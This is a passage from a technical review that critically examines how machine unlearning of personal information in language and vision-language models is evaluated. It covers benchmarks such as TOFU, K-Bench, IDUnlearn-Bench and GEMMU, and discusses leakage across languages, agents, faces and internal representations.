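|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Alternate preference optimisation | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
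| Representation misdirection | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

With no unlearning, the average over all styles was 87.5 per cent, so by this measure the four methods had achieved very little.

Prompts in the direct style did little more than ask for a full factual answer, yet they drew leakage about 80 per cent of the time, so most of the leakage needed no clever prompting. The study is better evidence about the forget quality score than about attackers. With just 40 questions, the score can detect only large differences, and a model can evidently score 0.999 and still write out many of the answers.

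### How much of the leakage is real?

One of the researchers read ten of the responses without knowing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. Two of the disagreements were false alarms by the judge. In one, it gave 0.739 to a response that said the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had an architect for a father and a journalist for a mother, when the correct answer is a florist and a game developer. The third was a clear disclosure that the judge scored at 0.190, just below the threshold. Gupta and colleagues picked the ten to cover every method and style, so they rightly don't treat seven in ten as an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

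They also point out that the judge's scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L (0.92). This is weak support, because ROUGE-L makes the same kind of mistake. The answer about the architect and the journalist matches 11 of the 14 words in the reference, for a recall of 0.79.

Retrying failed prompts makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flagged 10 per cent of responses and every prompt got up to five attempts (both figures invented), it would flag 41 per cent of prompts even for a model with no knowledge of the person.

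The audit's biggest weakness is that it lacks a control. Gupta and colleagues report no leakage rate for a model not trained on data about the two authors, although some of the answers are easy to guess. Their main example of a leak is the SimNPO model's correct answer that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but his surname means "the Kuwaiti". The audit also counted another response as a clear leak because it identified him as male.

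If $L_0$ is the leakage rate before unlearning, $L_U$ the rate afterwards and $L_R$ the rate for a reference model, the share of the real leakage that a method removed is

$$\frac{L_0-L_U}{L_0-L_R}$$

For SimNPO the numerator is 87.5 − 74.7, or 12.8 points. SimNPO would have removed 15 per cent of the leakage if a reference model never triggered the judge, 34 per cent if the reference model triggered it half the time, and 73 per cent if the reference model triggered it 70 per cent of the time.

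The paper doesn't define the "unprotected base model" behind the 87.5 per cent either. It is presumably the model after it had learned about the authors and before it had unlearned anything. If it were the original Llama, the 87.5 per cent would be a false-alarm rate.

Some of the knowledge certainly survived, though the study does not show how much. Two of the altered models reproduced whole sentences about the second author, Nikolai Abilov, word for word, and nobody could guess those sentences from his name.

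### Plain questions in other languages

Translated into seven languages and asked without strategic prompting, the 40 questions produced leakage in only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95 per cent). The leakage rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

This figure isn't comparable with the others, because leakage here meant a ROUGE-L score above 0.3 instead of a judge's verdict. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, which works badly across languages. An Arabic answer shares no words with an English reference, and Gupta and colleagues don't mention translating the references. They also don't report how well the model answered in these languages before unlearning. It learned about the authors in English, so it may never have been able to give the facts in Hindi.

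In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Lizzo and Heck tested unlearning across languages and got a less reassuring result. They used a version of *TOFU* with parallel questions and answers in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, plus Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed the forget quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages. Bilingual reviewers approved 93 to 99 per cent of the translations they sampled, so poor translation is unlikely to be the main cause.

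A follow-up experiment suggests a reason. Removing the part of the model's learned changes that the languages shared caused forgetting in all of them, while removing only the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

The failure shows that passing in English is weak evidence that a model would pass in other languages. It doesn't prove that anyone could get the facts by asking in Hindi, because unlearning may have damaged the model's Hindi.

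### Burying a fact under false ones

Some unlearning methods teach the model false statements about the person. Sun and colleagues call this obfuscation, and argue that it adds knowledge instead of removing any. They define the difference by how uncertain the model is, using the entropy of its answer:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and its maximum with five options is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, when all are equally likely. After real unlearning, the entropy should match that of a model trained without the fact. Obfuscation leaves the entropy lower because the probability moves to a few false answers. The model may then give the true answer again when a question rules out those false ones.

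Sun and colleagues tested this on five pairs of real people from WPU, with 238 multiple-choice questions. The options for each question were the true answer, a false answer from the obfuscation text, and three other false answers. The table compares Liu and colleagues' name-replacement method with Sun and colleagues' own, which trains the model to give every option equal probability when a question is about the target.

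| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | Probability of the planted falsehood | Accuracy on related facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 76.7% |
| Name replacement | 36.7% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 73.1% |
| Equal probabilities | 18.9% | 1.61 | 0.20 | 63.2% |

Average accuracy after name replacement was above the 20 per cent expected by chance, so the model still had some knowledge that it could use when shown the options. Accuracy varied widely between people. For one pair, it fell from 100 to 18 per cent after unlearning, but for another it rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

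The near-perfect result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the method trains a model to spread its probability evenly over multiple-choice options, which is what the test measures. Yes/no questions are a little more independent of the training. When the researchers forced this model to answer yes or no, it answered yes to 78 per cent of true statements about the targets and 58 to 66 per cent of false ones. The difference may reflect remaining knowledge, but there were only 23 true statements.

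On the same questions, the name-replacement model answered yes to everything about the targets. An evaluator who asked only about true statements would have given it a perfect recall score, even though its answers did not distinguish true statements from false ones.

Sun and colleagues also had no reference model. A model that had never read about Wilhelm Wattenbach might still guess from his name that he was born in a German town, so even probabilities may show more uncertainty than that model would have. They accept that obfuscation and unlearning have no clear boundary, since enough false statements might displace the true one.

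### Traces inside the model

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested open models on knowledge useful for cyberattacks and found that most of the unlearning methods they tried appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers to tell the difference.

A short proof by Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, shows why answers can't settle the matter. Suppose the last step of a network multiplies its internal activity $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce the output. If some non-zero vector $z$ satisfies $Wz=0$, then

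$$W(h+z)=Wh+Wz=Wh$$

A network could add $z$ to its internal activity for every forgotten example and for nothing else. Its outputs would be identical to a reference model's, but its internal activity would show exactly which examples it was supposed to have forgotten.

The experiments used image classifiers, not language models. In the main experiment, the researchers applied seven methods to make a network forget one of ten kinds of picture. Reference models trained from different random starting points also differ internally, so they trained ten to see how much variation was normal.

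The table covers three of the methods: SCRUB, SSD and Amnesiac. "Similarity" compares the network's internal activity on the forgotten pictures with that of the reference models, where 1 is a perfect match. The probe tries to identify the forgotten pictures from that activity. The last column shows how many rounds of training on five of the forgotten pictures the network needed to recognise the category 90 per cent of the time.

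| Network | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | Similarity | Probe accuracy | Rounds to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | 98.2% | – |
| Reference | 0% | 0.80 | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 74.7% | Never |

All three methods had worked, judging by the networks' answers, but no network was as similar internally to the reference models as the reference models were to one another.

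The probe identified 45 per cent of the forgotten pictures even in a network that had never trained on them, presumably because shapes and colours learned from other pictures help. So if the probe's accuracy is 70 per cent after unlearning, only about 25 points of that are evidence that information survived.

The checks also give conflicting results. Amnesiac's network kept the most information as measured by the probe, but did not relearn the category within the time allowed. SCRUB's network matched the reference on the probe and relearned the category fastest, though by the time it had done so it could no longer recognise any of the other categories. Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the normal range as evidence of a mismatch, but don't treat one inside it as proof of forgetting.

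Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, apply a similar idea to real people in language models. Their method, ERUF, records a model's internal activity on prompts about the target person and on prompts about others, and takes the difference between the two averages as the person's "signature":

$$d=\mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{target}})-\mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{others}})$$

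ERUF weakens activity in that direction and then trains LoRA parameters to reproduce the answers that result.

They evaluate it with two numbers. One is how often the model's responses mention the person's name. The other, EL10, is the total probability of words connected with the person over the first ten tokens of a response, divided by the same total before unlearning. If the name rarely appears but EL10 is above 1, they classify the result as obfuscation.

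After ERUF, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the name in 1.1 per cent of responses and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned it in 3.3 per cent, so both would have passed a test that only searched for names. But words connected with the person had become eleven times as probable as before in the Qwen model (an EL10 of 11), while in Llama they had fallen to one-twentieth of their earlier probability (an EL10 of 0.05).

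Mahmood and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B harder questions, many of which omitted or disguised the person's name. These questions recovered information 63.9 per cent of the time before unlearning and 20.2 per cent of the time after unlearning with ERUF. Three of the four comparison methods raised the rate to between 70 and 75 per cent. Even after ERUF, questions in other languages and conversations over several turns recovered some information.

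EL10 measures the probabilities of output words, although the paper presents it as a sign of internal activity. When there are too few other keywords, it also includes the tokens in the person's name, which ERUF's training directly penalises. The recovery test is better evidence than EL10. Because LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged, anyone who received the added parameters as a separate file could leave them out. Mahmood and colleagues describe their results as evidence that the person's representation has weakened, not as a guarantee of deletion.

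### Facts that surface when the model works as an agent

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which look up information and operate other software over several steps, so a fact can appear in places other than the final answer. The benchmark *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) checks six places: the model's written reasoning, its requests to other software, the replies it gets, the documents it retrieves, its answer, and a summary of the task. A fact counts as leaked if it appears in any of them.

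In one example, a filter removed the date of birth of an invented person, Robert Gill, from the agent's answer. A test that checked only the answer would have recorded a success, but the full date was still in the database's reply to the agent.

K-Bench puts each fact in only one place: the model's parameters, the prompt, or a store of documents the agent can search. When the fact was in the prompt or the store, the agent leaked it in 22 to 86 per cent of queries. Benchmarks like *TOFU* would show no leakage, because they test only the knowledge in the parameters.

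Those percentages matter to someone who asks a company to erase their data. If the company alters the model but leaves the person's file where its agent can search it, the agent can keep repeating the contents. The percentages don't measure whether unlearning works, since no change to a model's parameters can delete a record from a database.

Yu and colleagues also tested 20 published unlearning methods on facts stored in the parameters, and none was shown to remove them. After some methods, the agent could still state the facts when asked directly, while others broke the agent or failed to match a reference model. One method based on refusal training resisted every extraction attempt in the benchmark, but the researchers could not verify that the facts were gone. The best method varied by model.

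The benchmark assumes an observer who can read everything the agent produces. This assumption fits a company's engineers, or someone who obtains its logs, better than it fits most customers. Whether a date of birth in a hidden database reply counts as a leak depends on who can see it.

### When reliable non-disclosure is enough

Lizzo and Heck argue that a privacy claim must specify which methods fail to retrieve the information. They propose three increasingly demanding levels of test: the original benchmark questions; the same questions in other wordings, languages or scripts; and deliberate attempts to recover the information, including by retraining the model. They don't think any of these can certify deletion. They also argue that even when wider testing is too expensive, a fixed benchmark supports only the claim that the model passed that benchmark.

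Another objection is that many people don't need deletion. If a chatbot tells a false and damaging story about someone, that person mainly wants it to stop. If the company keeps the parameters private and the public sees only text, a model that reliably withholds the story gives that person most of what they want. The refusal-trained method in K-Bench might then be adequate. The European legal test of anonymity also depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use, not on every conceivable one.

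This is a good argument, but "reliably" is a high standard. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no leaks, we can be 95 per cent confident that the leakage rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 questions about a celebrity could still leak 100 times. The same rate might be acceptable for a private person whom users ask about ten times a year. The estimate also holds only for the kinds of question in the sample, and a determined attacker will try others.

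Suppressing knowledge protects a person much less once outsiders can download the parameters, because they can retrain the model or remove an added component. The company may also undo the suppression by accident when it next trains the model, so it would have to repeat the tests after every update. Refusals can also reveal information. If a chatbot discusses every minor politician in a town except one, a user may guess that that politician asked for removal.

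Stopping a model from disclosing information does not help someone who objects to the company having it at all. To meet that objection, the company would need evidence that the information has been removed, and a low score on direct questions is not enough.

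## People known by face as well as by name

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. In these vision-language models, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small network converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the text together, so a user can upload a photograph and ask where "this person" was born.

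A model that accepts images can identify a person without being given their name. From a picture of a face, it can give the person's name or directly give a fact such as their home address. It can identify the owner of a document even after someone has masked the name on it. It can also link two pictures to the same person. Unlearning that blocks questions containing the name may leave the model able to do any of these things.

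### What the model should still see

A model that has forgotten someone should still be able to describe a photograph of them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* that the user already has the picture, so making the model forget visible features would protect nobody and could damage its ability to interpret images. Their benchmark, FIUBench, targets only the private facts linked to a face. It pairs 400 computer-generated faces with health records, criminal histories and other details, and includes 20 questions about each face.

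Refusal training had the same weakness here as in text-only models. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it cut the share of correct keywords in answers about forgotten faces to 6.9 per cent, below the reference model's 13.3 per cent. But the membership inference score, which should be low after forgetting, was 64.2, against the reference model's 12.3.

Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) test both memory and vision in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*. Their S-MLLMUn Bench has 1,000 invented people, each with a generated face, a set of personal details and a medical image of an eye. The questions about a picture cover both memorised facts, such as where the person lives, and visible details, such as hair colour.

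KL minimisation, one of the methods tested, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about people it should remember. When asked which city a person lived in, the altered model wrote "The" and then repeated "is". It gave the same reply when asked the colour of someone's hair.

The table shows a judge model's scores out of 10 for LLaVA-OneVision, with 5 per cent of the people in the forget set. The first two columns cover memorised facts that the model has to recall from a picture. SMFA, the researchers' own method, trains the model to refuse and then discards the parameter changes that conflict most with what it should keep.

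| Model | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | Visible details | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 1.46 | 1.45 | 7.55 | 8.00 |
| After learning them | 7.48 | 7.69 | 7.56 | 7.92 |
| KL minimisation | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Refusal training | 4.77 | 6.03 | 6.31 | 7.89 |
| SMFA | 4.73 | 6.56 | 7.02 | 7.98 |

On forgetting alone, KL minimisation is nearly perfect. The other columns show that the model had stopped working.

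The coherence score detects gibberish but not falsehoods, because the judge is told to ignore whether an answer is true. A model altered with another method, Model Tailor, gave one person's location as Brisbane instead of Wellington, and its average coherence score was 7.94.

SMFA kept the model working but failed to remove much of what it was meant to forget. The model still scored 4.73 on those facts, much closer to 7.48 than it should be after a successful removal, since it scored 1.46 before it had learned about anyone. Zenglin Shi, who leads the team, acknowledges in a newspaper report by 王 (2026), *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, that questioning can still bring out some of the facts.

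### Four ways to reach one person

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces IDUnlearn-Bench, which tests the different routes separately. The benchmark has 60 invented people, each with 25 attributes and about 24 images, including six views of the face, four fingerprints, and documents such as medical and financial records. The researchers trained models on 10,050 direct questions about these people and tested them on another 4,860, or 81 per person. The examples in the table are illustrative.

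| Task family | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 2,520 | What is the ID number of the person with this fingerprint? |
| Identity access | 1,320 | Whose medical record is this? (The name is masked.) |
| Identity binding | 480 | Do this face and this document belong to the same person? |
| Identity reconstruction | 540 | Who is the friend of the person in this picture? |

Reconstruction questions resemble the multi-hop questions used for text, except that one of the clues may be a picture.

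The researchers tried seven unlearning methods on six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, though not every combination gave a valid result. The next table covers the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, after attempts to make it forget five people. The first four columns give the percentage of questions about those five that it still answered correctly, and the last gives attribute access for the other 55. MMUnlearner changes only the parameters that seem most relevant to the target, and the version in the table changes only those in the language part of the model. R2MU was designed for models that write out their reasoning.

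| Model | Attributes | Identity | Binding | Reconstruction | Attributes of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 15.24 | 27.27 | 0.00 | – | 13.90 |
| After learning them | 98.57 | 68.18 | 42.50 | 77.78 | 100.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 94.76 | 60.00 | 37.50 | 80.00 | 97.01 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 85.24 | 66.36 | 40.00 | 75.56 | 97.01 |
| Gradient difference | 44.76 | 55.45 | 77.50 | 73.33 | 73.25 |
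| MMUnlearner (language) | 40.00 | 40.91 | 92.50 | 46.67 | 79.48 |
| R2MU | 16.19 | 27.27 | 0.00 | 60.00 | 14.07 |

R2MU made the model forget everybody, as the last column shows, although its results in the other columns look excellent. Gradient difference more than halved attribute access but barely affected reconstruction.

Much of that reconstruction score may come from guessing. The published score for Qwen3-VL-2B before it learned the profiles is 27.78 per cent, which can't be right because 27.78 per cent of the 45 questions is twelve and a half. In the version of the test with one person to forget, the same model got about 57 per cent of all the reconstruction questions right before learning the profiles. A score of 73.33 per cent after unlearning is much less alarming if the model could reach 57 per cent without knowing anyone.

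A reference model's scores would show how much is guesswork. Sun, Li and colleagues trained such models for use in negative preference optimisation, but their results tables don't include the models' scores.

### Can unlearning make a person easier to identify?

After unlearning with gradient difference, the score for identity binding rose from 42.50 to 77.50 per cent, while attribute access fell. Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that reducing one privacy risk can increase another. If they are right, a model that no longer gives someone's address could have become better at confirming that two photographs show the same person.

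But the correct answer to every binding question is "yes", so a model that has only become more likely to say yes will score higher. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 binding questions before it had learned about any of these people, so the researchers exclude the LLaVA models from their conclusions about binding. In Qwen3-VL-2B, gradient difference also raised the binding score for the people the model was meant to remember, from 34.09 to 59.09. A general tendency to say yes could explain much of both increases.

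One result is harder to explain that way. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the language version of MMUnlearner raised binding for the forgotten people from 65.00 to 77.50 per cent but lowered it for everyone else from 52.27 to 30.23 per cent. The rise is only five more correct answers out of 40, so it is weak evidence at best.

An evaluator could resolve the question by adding pairs of pictures that show different people and calculating

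$$B=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{same person})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{different people})$$

A model that answers yes to every pair gets a $B$ of 0. If Qwen3-VL-2B answered yes to 77.5 per cent of matching pairs and 70 per cent of mismatched ones (the second figure is invented), $B$ would be only 0.075.

### Which facts survive

Sun, Li and colleagues also tested pairs of a person and an attribute that a model could link in both directions before unlearning. The table shows the percentage of these pairs that the model could still link after unlearning with the language version of MMUnlearner.

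| Question | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this person's attribute? | 16.67 | 40.00 | 4.00 |
| Whose attribute is this? | 66.67 | 100.00 | 60.00 |

This is roughly the opposite of the reversal curse, because the direction covered in training is the one that fails. The unlearning data contained direct questions about a person's attributes but no questions from attribute to person, which may be why the links from attribute to person survived. The pattern didn't hold in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where no reverse link survived but 20 per cent of the pairs still worked in the forward direction.

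Values that many people share are also more likely to survive unlearning. Sun, Li and colleagues counted an attribute as recovered if the model gave it in response to at least one of the person's name, face or fingerprint. Averaged over 15 tests of MMUnlearner, recovery was 100 per cent for gender, 98.67 for medication and 82.67 for nationality, but 41.33 for date of birth, 32.00 for address and 30.67 for ID number. They attribute this to training on the retain set, which keeps reinforcing values that the forgotten person shares with others. For example, 41 of the 60 people have "None" as their medication, while each ID number belongs to only one person.

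Guessing probably also contributes to the 100 per cent score for gender. With two possible genders and three chances, random guessing would be right at least once with probability $1-0.5^3$, or 87.5 per cent, and gender is usually visible in a face. The scoring rule, answer containment, may inflate the score further, since the reply "female" contains the reference "male". The 30.67 per cent for ID numbers is much stronger evidence of surviving knowledge, because an ID number is very unlikely to be guessed correctly.

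The routes also need separate tests because each can miss facts that another recovers. In Qwen3-VL-2B, after unlearning with the language version of MMUnlearner, prompting with the name recovered 24.64 per cent of attributes, with the fingerprint 40.58 per cent, and with the face 55.07 per cent. Together the three routes recovered 71.01 per cent, so an evaluator who used only names would have missed about two-thirds of what the model could still reveal.

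Removing knowledge of several people was usually harder than removing knowledge of one. Sun, Li and colleagues compared the two on five models and four task families, and more knowledge survived with five people in 16 of the 20 comparisons. In Qwen3-VL-2B, identity access after MMUnlearner was 4.55 per cent with one person and 40.91 per cent with five. But attribute access for everyone else was also lower in the one-person test (61.86 per cent, compared with 79.48), so part of the apparent success with one person was general damage.

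### Does forgetting a name carry over to a face?

A person who asks for erasure will probably supply a name and some facts, but a stranger may later ask the model about them using a photograph. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNLINK-VL, a benchmark that tests this situation. Its 250 real targets include people as well as landmarks, films, organisations and countries. Each fact has two matching questions, one that names the target, such as "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?", and one that asks the same thing about "the person in the image". The benchmark uses one picture of each target for unlearning and a different one for testing.

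The researchers kept only targets that both tested model families could recognise from the name and from the picture. This baseline matters because *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports that models in earlier image benchmarks often failed to memorise the injected facts in the first place.

The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the facts to forget when training updated all the parameters. "Text to picture" means that the unlearning used only text and the test used pictures.

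| Method | Text to text | Text to picture | Picture to picture | Picture to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

Forgetting carried over between text and pictures in both directions, but more of it carried over from pictures to text. With negative preference optimisation, unlearning from text cut accuracy by 41 per cent on text questions and 14 per cent on picture questions, while unlearning from pictures cut it by 45 per cent on picture questions and 26 per cent on text questions. The cause of this asymmetry is unclear, but it held for all four methods, with both LoRA and full training, and in a larger model with 32 billion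 parameters.

Taylor Swift was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania. After negative preference optimisation on text, the model replied that it didn't know the exact location when the question gave her name, but it answered "West Reading" when the question used her picture instead.

Even the best result in the table, 45.2, is more than half the original accuracy, and the figure was 53.8 when the researchers reworded the questions. The averages also combine people with other kinds of target, so they don't show whether unlearning works differently for faces than for landmarks. For a real request, the developer should at least test with photographs. Including photographs in the forget set would probably help too, but the person would then have to give the developer more personal data to have some removed.

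### New pictures of the same person

Unlearning may also teach a model to withhold facts about a person only when it sees the picture used in training. A test with the same picture would miss this failure. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces GEMMU, a benchmark that uses five pictures of each subject for unlearning and ten others for testing. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The researchers found that scores on the training pictures could make a method look better than it was, both at forgetting what it should and at keeping the rest. The gap between training and test scores was much smaller for text questions.

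The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GEMMU's multiple-choice questions with new pictures. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's predictions on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.

| Method | Forget: question with picture | Forget: question with name | Keep: question with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 68.6 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
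| Gradient difference | 13.9 | 31.1 | 56.7 |
| SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 |
| Representation misdirection | 2.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Representation misdirection stopped the model from linking a person's picture to the facts about them, but anyone who knew the name could still get almost all of those facts. Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *PPU-Bench*, a test on 500 public figures, that attempts to remove a whole person often suppress the visual identity instead of the facts. That might satisfy someone who mainly fears that strangers will identify them from a snapshot, but not someone who asked for the facts to be erased.

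Accuracy of 2.5 or 3.1 per cent is also far below chance, so the model may still be identifying the correct answers and avoiding them, or it may no longer be choosing any of the options.

GEMMU's test set uses new pictures but only rewords the training questions, so, as with *TOFU*, training on the retain set can inflate the score for retained knowledge. After unlearning with gradient difference, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank text questions about subjects it was meant to keep rose from 65.8 to 87.5 per cent. The evaluator should hold back from training some facts about those subjects as well as some pictures.

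### Why injected identities may be easier to remove

Chew, Lu and colleagues also compared unlearning of real faces the model knew from pretraining with unlearning of invented people whose details they had injected. Under the same settings, negative preference optimisation removed most of the injected knowledge in the first pass through the training data, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods had little effect and others broke the model.

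They support this with a proposition about the cost of forgetting. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's parameters after pretraining, and let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the score on the target must fall. If the target's facts were injected later, the developer can go back to $\theta_0$, which costs nothing in other pretrained knowledge. If the facts were already in $\theta_0$, the loss of other knowledge is at least

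$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0$$

The result depends on three assumptions about small changes to the parameters:

- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance that the parameters move. To lower it by $\gamma$, they must therefore move at least $\gamma/K$.
- The original model is already close to its best on other knowledge, so a small change can improve that knowledge at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit of distance.
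- Any movement of length $d$, in any direction, also carries a penalty to other knowledge of at least $\mu d^2/2$.

The penalty grows with the square of the distance, while the possible gain grows only in proportion to it. The proposition also requires $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/2K$, which ensures that the parameters must move far enough for the penalty to exceed the gain. With invented values of $\gamma=0.6$, $K=2$, $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.05$, the parameters must move at least 0.3, and the loss is at least 0.045 − 0.015, or 0.03. If the target score has to fall twice as far, the minimum loss is 0.15, five times as much.

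The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which rules out any direction in which the parameters could move without harming other knowledge. This is close to assuming the conclusion. Chew, Lu and colleagues call the assumption strong and describe the result as conditional.

Returning to $\theta_0$ removes the injected facts, but it also erases everyone else the model learned about in the extra training, including the people in the retain set. R2MU did almost exactly this in IDUnlearn-Bench, where it counts as a failure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the proposition for the claim that tests on invented people make unlearning look too easy.

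### A learning rate that reversed the ranking

The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Benchmarks often use the same rate for every method, and the choice of rate can decide which method wins. Chew, Lu and colleagues compared KL minimisation with representation misdirection on LLaVA-1.5-7B, scoring each method by its average on the retain set minus its average on the forget set. Representation misdirection won clearly at a rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL minimisation seemed to do nothing, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at $5\times10^{-5}$.

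They therefore searched for the best settings for each of nine methods, using only the training pictures to choose. Gradient difference and SCRUB, two of the oldest and simplest methods, took the top places on one model or the other. MANU, a newer method that removes selected neurons, came sixth on one model and fifth on the other. It had beaten gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench, an earlier benchmark that *SIEVE* (2026) describes as having 500 invented people and 153 celebrities. The new ranking isn't final either, because methods rank higher if they train on the retained facts or push scores on the forgotten ones below chance.
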